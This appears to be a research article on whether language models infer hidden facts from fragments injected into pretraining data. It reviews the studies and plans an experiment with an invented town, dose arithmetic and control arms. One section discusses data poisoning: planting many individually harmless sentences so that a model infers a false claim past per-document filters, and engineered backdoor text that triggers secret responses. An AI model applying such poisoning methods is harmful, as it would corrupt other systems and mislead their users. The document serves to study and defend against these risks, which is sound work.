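# Measuring how language models infer hidden facts from fragments injected into pretraining data

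## What the experiment asks, and what fine-tuning studies have shown

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Much of what it can later state about the world was stated explicitly in those documents. Sometimes, however, a model infers a fact that no document states from small pieces of evidence spread across many documents, and can then answer questions about that fact without any of the documents in its prompt. This is called inductive out-of-context reasoning.

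Nearly all the direct evidence that models can infer a hidden fact from scattered hints comes from small experiments in which the model trained on almost nothing but the hints. In pretraining, a few thousand hints would be spread among billions of unrelated sentences, and nobody has yet shown whether a model still combines them there. An experiment could test this by inserting a known number of hints into an open training run, training a second model without them, and measuring how the difference between the two models grows with the number of hints.

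### The vocabulary of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the actual next token. Each adjustment, computed from a batch of text, is a training step. Pretraining is the long first phase, which starts from random parameters and uses general text such as web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

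Experimenters often measure the log-probability of an answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, in units called nats. If a change in the training data raises the probability of the right answer from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, people reading the model's replies won't notice, but the log-probability rises by 0.69 nats, as much as it would if the probability rose from 30% to 60%. Log-probability can therefore show an effect long before the model starts to give the right answer.

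### Inferring a fact that no document states

The formal definition comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. It starts with a hidden state $z$, one of a set $Z$ of possibilities. A first function of $z$ generates the training documents and a second one generates the test questions:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The latent fact is the value of $z$, which the documents jointly imply but none of them states. A fragment is one short text that carries a little of the evidence. The questions $Q$ must differ in form from the documents, and a model must be unable to do well on them without having learned $z$. No training document may appear in the prompt at test time, which makes the reasoning "out-of-context". The reasoning is "inductive" because the model has to combine evidence from many documents to infer $z$.

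Suppose a code name stands for a real city. A fragment that gives the city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known place, narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which is correct. If a document stated outright that the code name meant Paris, the model would only have to recall that fact.

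Two-step deduction differs from induction. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer by one of the researchers behind the 2024 work, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", without written working, has presumably combined two stated facts (she was born in 1989, he won in 1989) while answering. In the inductive case, some of the reasoning could happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict the fragments. Evans concedes that it is often unclear whether a model reasoned or memorised. Invented names and places remove much of that doubt, since there was nothing to memorise.

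Training text can entail a latent fact or only make it more likely. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish entailment, where the conclusion must follow, from what they call statistical generalisation. In their example, the training text says that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, but never gives her native language. Each detail makes it more likely that her native language is French, but none proves it.

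### The 2024 experiments

Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4 on documents that each contained a small piece of evidence.

| Task | Example of a latent fact | One training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A certain coin lands heads 70% of the time | The result of one flip | What is the chance of heads? |
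| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What function does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The data come from two functions, x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs and outputs of one of the two, with no name attached | Which functions are in use? |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X2 + X3 + X1 is odd | What is the value of X2? |

The Locations task is the obvious template for a pretraining test. The team replaced the names of five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random five-digit codes. For each hidden city, it picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. It then wrote one question about distance and one about compass direction for each pair, each in five phrasings, which gives 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities add another 45, for 5,045 per city and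 25,225 in all. The team added a random error of up to 200 km either way to every distance, to prevent an exact match with figures from pretraining, and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km. The dose, meaning the number of fragments about one latent fact, was therefore 5,045, but those fragments held only about a thousand distinct observations, each in five wordings.

Ten copies of GPT-3.5 were each fine-tuned for one pass through such a dataset, with different code numbers, comparison cities and phrasings. Asked which city a code number stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time on average. Asked to pick a common local food from a list in which the wrong options came from nearby countries, they put 57% of their probability on the right one. This required inferring the country from the code number and the food from the country, and the fine-tuning data mentioned neither countries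 nor food. On the training task itself, predicting distances to far-off cities, the typical error was 283 km. That error reflects a limit in the models' learning rather than in the evidence, since by a rough calculation a least-squares fit to 500 distances with errors of that size would locate a city to within about 10 km.

A model may answer "Paris" correctly only because it tends to give that answer to any question of that type. For free-form questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right answer with the average probability of the same answer on questions of the same type about other code numbers. This shuffled-prompt baseline changes only the test questions, not the training data. It is harder to beat than the original model, which often refuses to answer questions about an unfamiliar city and so scores artificially low. In the Functions task, which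 has 19 functions, a model that always picked one at random would score 1 in 19 on both the baseline and the real test. For multiple-choice questions in Locations, where refusal is less of a problem, they used the original model as the comparison.

The team also tried putting the documents directly into the prompt, up to 200 at a time, without letting the model write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning in every task, and it essentially failed in Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. This suggests that the model probably inferred the latent fact during fine-tuning, not when it was asked the question. If it can't work out the city from distances in the prompt, it is unlikely to be doing so from memorised distances when asked. The comparison is limited evidence, because the team picked tasks that suited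 fine-tuning and made no special effort to optimise the prompts.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring the hidden facts in all four tasks where the team ran both models (Functions was too expensive to run on both). In three of the four, it was no better at the training task, so a better fit to the fragments can't explain the gain. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI doesn't disclose their architecture or fine-tuning method. Both models are also far behind current ones.

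The failures are at least as useful for planning. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even though the data included distances to nearby Turkish towns. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model's prior expectation that a city in a question is famous outweighed the evidence, so the team hid only famous cities. The models failed to learn some affine functions (a multiplication plus a constant), and they did poorly on Mixture of Functions, though better than the baseline. Results varied a lot between runs and between wordings of a question. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could infer hidden facts this way in any setting that mattered for safety.

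They did not test how few examples would be enough, and left that to future work. For Coins, the statistical minimum for any learner to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence is about 122 flips. For the other tasks, they showed only that some thousands of fragments were enough, not how performance changes with fewer. They offered two opposite guesses about pretraining. It might make inference harder, since real data are heterogeneous and mostly irrelevant to any one latent fact, or the same variety might help.

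### What later studies added

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. The team repeated Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The model showed almost no inference in either task when every layer had an add-on, but with an add-on in a single well-chosen layer, it did well on a test function and passably on Locations. That add-on had learned little more than a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Training such a vector directly, and adding it only where the code name occurs, produced the same inferences.

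They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, or of multiplying by three and adding two, and that fine-tuning causes it to activate whenever the code name appears. If so, "reasoning" may overstate what the model does, and linking a new name to an existing concept during pretraining might take only a small change to the model. But early in pretraining the concept may not exist yet, and fragments that arrive then would have nothing to link to. The near-failure of the all-layer version is also a reason for caution about negative results, since the same model and data produced opposite results under two training set-ups.

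Mehri and Schütze studied what predicts which latent facts a model will infer. They took relations that models already know, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that Paris went with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on some of the places, without any hint of the rule, and tested whether the models also said "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the best predictor was how accurately a linear classifier could read the original relation from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for the model's recall of the original facts, the size of the relation and the frequency of its subjects in pretraining text, so a model can recall a fact and still be unable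 to use it to infer others.

Models have remained unreliable outside such favourable cases. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the arrangement. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o identified Pangolin, which always answers in German, but had difficulty identifying the others. Examples of Axolotl, which prefers words that start with a vowel, made the model less likely to give Axolotl's name than when it saw no examples.

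*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives the most direct reason to doubt that fine-tuning results carry over to pretraining. Park trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, which were identified to the model only by number. The trained model's activations contained a recognisable world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Mixing distance data into other fine-tuning data also made the results worse. In those mixed runs, errors in reading a new city's coordinates from the activations were nearly ten times as large as in runs without distances. However, a model trained on the invented cities from the beginning placed them as well as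 any others.

This result complicates using Locations as a guide, because Locations relies on distances as evidence. In Park's set-up, at least, facts were easier to integrate through pretraining than through fine-tuning. But these networks were trained only on city numbers and geometry, and the from-scratch model was probably trained on the invented cities in all seven tasks. If so, the two conditions differed in more than the phase of training.

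### From a fine-tuning set to a pretraining corpus

A concrete run gives a sense of the gap. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens, using the open data and code of the OLMo 2 family. Suppose somebody had added the Locations dose to that run, in fragments of about 60 tokens, a sentence or two each:

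$$\frac{5{,}045 \times 60}{210{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{302{,}700}{210{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is a share of 1.4 parts per million, where the share is the fragments' tokens divided by all training tokens. In the original fine-tuning set, fragments about one hidden city made up a fifth of the examples, and those about all five cities made up the whole set. The dose is the same in pretraining as in fine-tuning, but one city's share has fallen by a factor of roughly 140,000. Dilution means lowering the share by adding other text while keeping the dose fixed.

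Dilution also spreads the fragments out in time. Treutlein and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, so each training step contained about six fragments on every hidden city, all pushing the parameters in the same direction. The 210-billion-token run took 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. If the fragments were spread evenly through that run, one would appear every 20 steps and make up one part in 35,000 of its batch. The model could forget some of each fragment before the next arrived.

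Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once in their training run. These included tests of stated facts about invented entities, mathematical reasoning, leaked benchmark answers, memorisation, forgetting and poisoning, but none covered inferred facts. The experiment on stated facts gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Its texts took up 26 million tokens, about 86 times the hypothetical Locations dose, though they described many entities. Even with an algorithm adjusting how often the texts appeared, the finished model answered only 25% of the factual questions correctly.

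Other pretraining studies are closely related. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports experiments that add or remove documents relevant to a stated fact. Adding them generally promotes learning but does not guarantee it, and removing them does not always prevent it. Models may have inferred the fact from the remaining documents, but relevant documents that the search missed would explain the result equally well. The evidence for inference is stronger for grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's behaviour, and checks the estimates by retraining. Most of the 60,000 top-ranked sentences for each grammatical phenomenon contained no direct instance of it. Models therefore do learn from indirect evidence in pretraining, at least when a language supplies an enormous amount of it, whereas a latent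 fact about one town is supported only by its own fragments.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test, which would inject known doses of fragments about a latent fact into pretraining data and measure the dose-response curve. Anyone planning one has to reason from studies of memorisation, how models learn stated facts, benchmark contamination (test questions that leak into training data) and data poisoning.

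### Why the answer matters

The original motive was to censor dangerous knowledge. A developer might delete every passage that explains how to make a pathogen but leave standard laboratory protocols from which a model could piece the method together. Removing the explicit text still achieves a lot. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from pretraining data token by token. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. The filter worked better on larger models.

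Marosi and Antal (2026) report a less reassuring result in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models only on games without checks, then showed them the first check of a new game. The models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, against 68 to 71% for models trained on the full data. The rest of the corpus had partly made up for the missing games. They consider this compatible with the medical result because a filtered model falls further behind as training goes on, while the missing skill becomes easier to teach. However, nearly every game in the data helps a model learn a skill such as chess, and it is doubtful that a single arbitrary fact would have such broad support.

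The other worry is poisoning, in which somebody plants text in the training data to change what a model learns. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows text injected into web pages through crawling, extraction and filtering to see whether it ends up in training data. Some earlier work targeted Wikipedia, which accounts for 0.067% of the documents in one modern dataset. The open web makes up far more of a typical corpus. A filter that scores documents one at a time can catch an explicit false claim. But if an attacker left the claim out and planted thousands of sentences from which the model could infer it, such as distances between towns, the filter would let them through because each is harmless by itself.

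*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that specially engineered text in pretraining data can teach a model secret responses to secret prompts, even when neither occurs in the corpus. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, a ceiling about 35 times the share in the Locations calculation. The study designed this text by gradient-based optimisation, which searches for input that moves the model towards the secret, whereas ordinary sentences about distances can influence a model only through their meaning.

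Such sentences are a threat only if a fixed number of them still lets a model infer the hidden fact as the rest of the dataset grows, because an attacker controls how many fragments to publish but not how much other text a developer collects. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes from earlier work that conventional poisoning takes surprisingly few documents, whatever the size of the dataset. Nobody knows whether that also holds when a model has to combine pieces of evidence.

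## Writing the fragments and their control texts

When writing the fragments, the experimenter decides how much evidence each one carries, which partly determines whether a fixed number of them is enough to reveal a latent fact.

### Choosing the latent fact

The fact should be invented, so that the model can't recall it from other text. A false belief about an invented town also does no harm if the experimenter later releases the model. The possible answers should form a short, known list, so that the experimenter can calculate how strongly each fragment supports each answer and what score to expect from guessing. The inference must also be one that a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters can make. A model that hasn't learned where Nairobi is can't locate a town from its distance to Nairobi, however often the fragments appear in its training data.

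The experimenter can check that background knowledge in advance on a finished model of the same size. Mehri and Schütze's results suggest avoiding any relation that a linear classifier can't read accurately from the model's activations. Asking for a country is also safer than asking for a city, because GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul when the evidence pointed to Ankara.

An experiment needs many latent facts of the same type, with the answers assigned at random, so that differences between individual facts average out. Even similar facts can give very different results. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition of the function x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having inferred x + 5. The paper offers several guesses about the reason but no firm explanation.

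### Measuring evidence in bits

The usual measure of evidence is a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the fragment if one answer were true, divided by its probability if another answer were true. The logarithm to base 2 expresses this in bits:

$$\text{evidence for } z_1 \text{ over } z_2 = \log_2 \frac{P(d \mid z_1)}{P(d \mid z_2)}$$

Here $d$ is the fragment, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two possible values of the latent fact. One bit doubles the odds, and the bits from independent fragments add up. The four obvious types of latent fact differ widely on this measure.

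| Latent fact | Possible answers | Evidence in one fragment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a town, from distances | Any list of countries | Adjustable | The model needs a good map of the world |
| Which way a coin leans, from flips | 70% or 30% heads | 0.49 bits on average | A guess is right half the time |
| A function, from inputs and outputs | 19 functions | Often all 4.2 bits needed | One fragment can be enough |
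| A person's trait, from dialogue | 10 personas | Has to be estimated | One line can almost state the trait |

If a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, each head gives 1.22 bits of evidence for 70%, and each tail gives the same amount against it. A 70% coin therefore gives an average of 0.49 bits per flip. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one is much harder, because each flip gives only about 0.04 bits on average. The models in *Connecting the Dots* also exaggerated the biases they learned, giving heads a probability above 90% for coins that landed heads 80% of the time. It is therefore better to ask which way a coin is biased than how strongly.

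Functions have the opposite problem. Of the 19 functions in the same study, only division by three with rounding down turns 19 into 6, so a reader who knows the list can identify it from the single fragment "f(19) = 6". A model could therefore give the right answer without combining fragments. Adding random errors to the outputs would solve this but make the functions harder to learn.

For traits, there is a precedent in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of open models, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with additions. Some additions were chats in which a speaker with a random username talks in keeping with a persona that no training document describes. One persona describes the speaker as cringing at country music, and in the chat the speaker says of it, "yuck, i hate it", which nearly gives the answer away. Nobody can calculate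 the likelihood ratio of such a line either, though people or a language model could estimate it by guessing the trait from the line alone. Each username apparently belongs to a single conversation, so the test doesn't require a model to combine evidence from different documents.

### A worked example: the town of Zelbrin

Distances give the experimenter the most control. In the example used here, an invented town called Zelbrin lies just outside one of eight European capitals, and the model must infer which country it is in. The town, its fragments and the results calculated for it are hypothetical, but the distances between real cities are correct to the nearest 100 km.

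| Capital | From New York | From Delhi | From Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 5,100 km | 7,100 km | 7,300 km |
| Madrid | 5,800 km | 7,300 km | 6,200 km |
| Stockholm | 6,300 km | 5,600 km | 6,900 km |
| Vienna | 6,800 km | 5,600 km | 5,800 km |
| Warsaw | 6,900 km | 5,300 km | 6,100 km |
| Rome | 6,900 km | 5,900 km | 5,400 km |
| Bucharest | 7,700 km | 4,800 km | 5,200 km |
| Athens | 7,900 km | 5,000 km | 4,600 km |

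Each fragment gives Zelbrin's distance from one of the three reference cities, as in "From Nairobi to Zelbrin, the pilot reckoned, was about 6,300 kilometres." The experimenter adds a random error to each true distance, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 800 km, and rounds the result. The average evidence in one fragment for the true location over a rival is then

$$\frac{(d_1 - d_2)^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

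where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances of the two places from the reference city and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. Halving the error quadruples the evidence, so the experimenter can make a fragment as strong or as weak as the test requires.

Suppose Zelbrin is near Warsaw. Its distance from New York hardly helps to distinguish Poland from Austria or Italy. Its distances from Delhi and Nairobi are more useful, but with the fragments divided equally among the three reference cities, the average fragment provides only 0.07 bits of evidence for Poland over Austria, compared with 0.37 bits over Italy and 2.9 bits over Ireland. The next table shows what an ideal reader would believe after different numbers of fragments if the errors averaged out. This reader knows the map and the size of the errors, and starts with equal odds.

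| Fragments | Poland | Austria | Italy | Sweden | Romania | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 32% | 28% | 15% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| 12 | 60% | 35% | 3% | 2% | <1% | <1% |
| 30 | 80% | 20% | <1% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% | <1% | <1% | <1% | <1% |

Three fragments make Ireland, Spain and Greece very unlikely, and after twelve only Poland and Austria are serious candidates. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 for Poland over Austria takes about 100 fragments. Without Austria on the list, 18 would give the same odds against the closest remaining rival, so the choice of candidates matters as much as the size of the errors. In practice the errors don't average out exactly, and about one in fifteen sets of 99 fragments would favour Austria by chance. The experimenter should repeat the calculation on the fragments actually written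 and replace any set that favours the wrong country. A real model will extract less information than the ideal reader does, so these figures are a lower limit on the number of fragments needed.

The same arithmetic shows whether any single fragment reveals too much about the country. A typical distance from New York raises the probability of Poland from 12.5% to only 19%, but the distance from New York to a town near Dublin would raise the probability of Ireland to 43%. If that is too high, the experimenter can enlarge the errors or drop Ireland from the list. The calculation doesn't cover hints in the wording, such as a mention of the local currency, so it is worth showing each fragment on its own to a strong language model and asking for the country. The model's guesses should be no more accurate than the distance alone allows.

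The choice of reference cities can also leak the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, the known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so a careful reader could work out roughly where it was from the area with no reference cities, without using the distances. Using the same reference cities for every invented town avoids this.

### The four control arms

Training on the fragments could raise the probability the model gives "Poland" for reasons other than inference, or fail to raise it for reasons other than dilution. Four further arms help to distinguish between these explanations.

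| Arm | Training text about the town | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | None | The model favours that country anyway |
| Shuffled control | The same sentences with scrambled evidence | Seeing the name and the format is enough to raise the probability |
| Fact stated outright | "Zelbrin is in Poland", in varied wordings, at the same dose | The model can't learn even a stated fact at this dose |
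| Undiluted fine-tuning | The fragments alone, trained into the same checkpoint | The model can't make the inference at all |

The **no-fragments** arm is a twin run, a training run identical to the injected one except for the injected text. It is necessary because an invented name can carry information. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people, with names chosen to suit their nationalities, and models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a nationality from the name. For a latent fact, the experimenter should instead assign names to countries at random.

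**Shuffled control.** A model's familiarity with a format also changes the probabilities it assigns. *Hubble* models trained on some of the biographies gave a higher likelihood to unseen biographies of the same form. A shuffled control has the same wording and number of fragments as the real set, so it produces this format effect without allowing the model to infer the hidden fact.

Simply shuffling the distances among New York, Delhi and Nairobi in Zelbrin's fragments would produce a control that teaches the model a different latent fact. The average distance from each city becomes about 6,100 km, which happens to fit Vienna better than any other capital on the list. After 99 such fragments, an ideal reader would prefer Austria to the next-best candidate by more than 200 to 1.

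A better method uses eight towns, one near each capital, and swaps their names at random among the fragments. Each name then gets a mixture of distances from the fragments for all eight towns. The mixture still fits Vienna best, because Vienna is the most central of the eight capitals, but this effect is the same for every name. The experimenter can cancel it by comparing the probability of "Poland" for Zelbrin with its probability for the other seven towns.

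One control text states the hidden fact outright. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They tested the models on sentences copied from a passage, on paraphrases, and on sentences that required combining several parts of the passage. Training on the passage raised the log-probability of the right answer in all three cases, most for the copied sentences and least for the combinations. Combining hints from separate documents is presumably harder still. So if a model learns nothing from the plain statement at a given dose, its failure to infer the fact from fragments at that dose is uninformative. Even at equal doses, the plain statement provides more evidence than the fragments,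 because a single copy settles the question.

**Undiluted fine-tuning.** This arm tests whether a failure in pretraining happened because dilution prevented the inference or because the model could never have made it. If the fine-tuned model can name the country but the pretrained one shows no gain, the model has the ability and something about the diluted training prevented the inference. A failure in the fine-tuning arm is much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues saw almost no inference on Locations and Functions when they put add-ons in every layer. When they used a single layer, the best one was the 2nd for one function but the 15th for Tokyo. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports that models failed a related test after standard fine-tuning, then passed its simpler form once the training set included paraphrases. The experimenter should therefore try several fine-tuning methods before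 concluding that a model lacks the ability.

Park's trouble with distances arose in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, so Zelbrin's fragments could likewise fail in the fine-tuning arm and still work in the pretraining run. Fine-tuning on a combination of angles and compass directions worked well for placing Park's invented cities, so a separate set of fragments that gives directions but no distances would be a useful backup.

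Most of these arms can share one training run if each has its own set of town names. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one of their kinds of inserted text, to test whether the kinds interfered with each other. These models behaved much like the one trained with all of them.

### Wording the fragments

Distances let each fragment report a new observation in new words, so no fragment needs to repeat another. If observations are scarce, the experimenter has to choose between exact copies and paraphrases. Chang and colleagues compared the two by inserting either the same passage ten times or ten different versions of it. Exact copies produced a larger immediate rise in log-probability, but the models forgot them faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level. With paraphrases, the models did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the originals.

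The paraphrase experiments in *Hubble* support this, with one exception. At high doses, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. But training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, did not help the models answer the original questions. Paraphrases are still the better default, because the test questions for a latent fact must differ in form from the fragments. However, paraphrasing a fragment adds no evidence, so five wordings of one distance count as five fragments in the dose but as one observation when calculating bits.

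**Names.** A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, might split "Zelbrin" into two, three or four pieces, and might do so differently at the start of a line than after a space. If the model attaches the concept of Poland to the name's tokens, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, inconsistent splitting would spread the evidence across several token sequences. *Connecting the Dots* gave its functions random six-letter names of three tokens each, but names that began with "py" sometimes led GPT-3.5 to reply with something like Python's internal label for a function instead of a definition. Splits also vary between models. The *Hubble* models have Llama 3's architecture but use OLMo's tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens compared with Llama's 128,000, so a name that suits one may not suit the other.

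Word order matters more in pretraining than in the fine-tuning experiments, where the training documents were questions and answers and the models trained only on the answers. In pretraining, a model trains on every token, so most of what it learns from a fragment has nothing to do with the distance. In "Zelbrin is 6,300 km from Nairobi", the model has to predict the number before it reaches the name of the reference city. It can use the town's location directly to predict the distance only if both place names come first, as in the pilot's sentence.

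**Length.** A longer document looks more like an ordinary web page, but it increases the inserted text's share of the training data without adding evidence, and it surrounds the stated distance with more unrelated text. The texts inserted in *Hubble* averaged about 98 tokens. At 60 tokens each, 99 fragments about Zelbrin would total 5,940 tokens. Each fragment should fit inside one training sequence (2,048 tokens in *Hubble*), or the town's name may end up in one sequence and the distance in another.

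*Hubble* used both templated and realistic text. Its invented biographies followed a template, so the team could ask about each detail separately and vary how much of the biography to put in the prompt. It also inserted the opening sentences of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which allowed only one kind of test because the details were often ambiguous or missing. But when the prompt gave only a name and nationality, the models generally did worse on details that came later in the template, so the tests partly measured the position of each detail.

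A compromise is to have a language model write several hundred realistic passages with blanks for the town, the reference city and the distance, and then have a program fill them in. The language model isn't given the town's location, so its passages can't hint at the answer. The program uses the same passages for the real and shuffled fragments, so their wording is identical outside the blanks.

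### Removing text that would spoil the count

The dose is only accurate if the rest of the corpus contains no other copies. Wei and colleagues searched their corpus with Infini-gram, a tool that finds exact strings in large text collections. If an inserted text had between 11 and 40 tokens, they removed any document that contained all of it. For a longer text, they searched for runs of consecutive tokens half its length, starting at every quarter. For a 60-token fragment, these would be the 30-token runs that start at its 1st, 16th and 31st tokens. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total, and trained both models in each pair on the cleaned corpus. Very short texts, such as some test questions, would have matched too many harmless documents, so the team dropped those texts from the insertions instead of removing the documents.

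The main search is simpler for Zelbrin. If the name occurs anywhere in the corpus, the experimenter should choose another. Anyone who resumes training from a published checkpoint can't instead remove the earlier documents that contain the name, because the model has already trained on them.

Exact matching misses text that has the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much it misses in the training data of Olmo 3, a more recent open model. They converted all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each benchmark problem, they retrieved the most similar texts and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough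 to solve the other. They found at least one of these semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

The team then ran published decontamination methods on the pairs it had confirmed. The best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs, and all the methods together removed only 10.9% and 0.57%. The remaining duplicates can affect results. When the team included four synthetic duplicates of each problem from half of a reasoning benchmark in 10,000 fine-tuning examples, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than without the duplicates.

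An embedding search followed by a language model's judgement is therefore a sensible check for a latent fact about the real world. It takes a lot of compute, since embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 processors. It also compares only one document at a time with one target, so it could miss a hundred documents that jointly imply a fact if none of them would be judged a duplicate on its own. Inventing the town avoids this problem, since no other document can be about it.

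If some leak remains, comparing the twin runs limits its effect, because a leak that both runs share can't by itself create a difference between them. Spiesberger and colleagues reasoned the same way about models whose original training data they couldn't inspect, since earlier exposure affects the clean and contaminated versions alike. But a shared leak still raises the probability of the right answer from the start, which leaves less room for the fragments to raise it further.

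## Choosing doses and placing the fragments in the training stream

When the corpus contains no other text about an invented town, the experimenter alone decides how many fragments the model sees and when. Timing matters too, because the model loses part of what it learned from one fragment before it reaches the next.

### Dose, share and spacing

Suppose a run of $T$ tokens contains $N$ evenly spread fragments about one latent fact, each $L$ tokens long. Then

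$$\text{dose} = N, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{NL}{T}, \qquad \text{spacing} = \frac{T}{N}$$

The share multiplied by the spacing always equals $L$. With evenly spread fragments of a fixed length, neither can change without the other.

The *Hubble* models are an example. Wei and colleagues trained them on about 2.1 million tokens per step (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). When a text appeared 256 times in 100 billion tokens, its copies were about 186 steps apart. In 500 billion tokens, the same 256 copies were about 930 steps apart and made up a fifth as much of the corpus. The models memorised less from the larger corpus at the same dose, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the longer gaps from that of the smaller share. Each copy made up the same fraction of its own batch in both runs, which suggests that the longer gaps were the cause. However, the larger run also continued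 for longer after the last copy, and its learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the parameters) fell more slowly.

Other changes to the design affect the three quantities differently.

| Change | Dose | Share | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated text to the corpus | Same | Falls | Grows |
| Add fragments about the same town | Rises | Rises | Shrinks |
| Pack the same fragments into part of the run | Same | Same over the whole run | Shrinks |
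| Pad each fragment with neutral text | Same | Rises | Same |

Packing is the most useful of these because it changes the spacing without a second corpus. In a run of 100,000 steps, 256 fragments packed into a quarter of the run are about 98 steps apart, the same as 1,024 fragments spread over all of it. Comparing the packed towns with towns whose 256 fragments are spread evenly over the whole run shows the effect of spacing at a fixed dose, and comparing them with the 1,024-fragment towns shows the effect of dose at a fixed spacing. The position of the packed stretch also matters, so different towns need to be packed into different parts of the run.

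### *Hubble*'s insertion procedure

Wei and colleagues inserted their texts in five steps:

1. They assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Smaller datasets used only powers of 16.
2. For each copy, they picked a training sequence from the ordinary run. A sequence is a string of documents joined end to end, with a special token at each boundary.
3. They chose a boundary between two documents and spliced the text in there, with a boundary token on either side, so that it looked like any other document.
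4. They trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the inserted text.
5. They put no more than one inserted text in any sequence.

The twin runs therefore trained on nearly identical text in the same order. The 818,000 insertions changed 1.67% of the sequences in the smaller corpus but only 0.08% of its tokens, averaging 17 insertions per batch.

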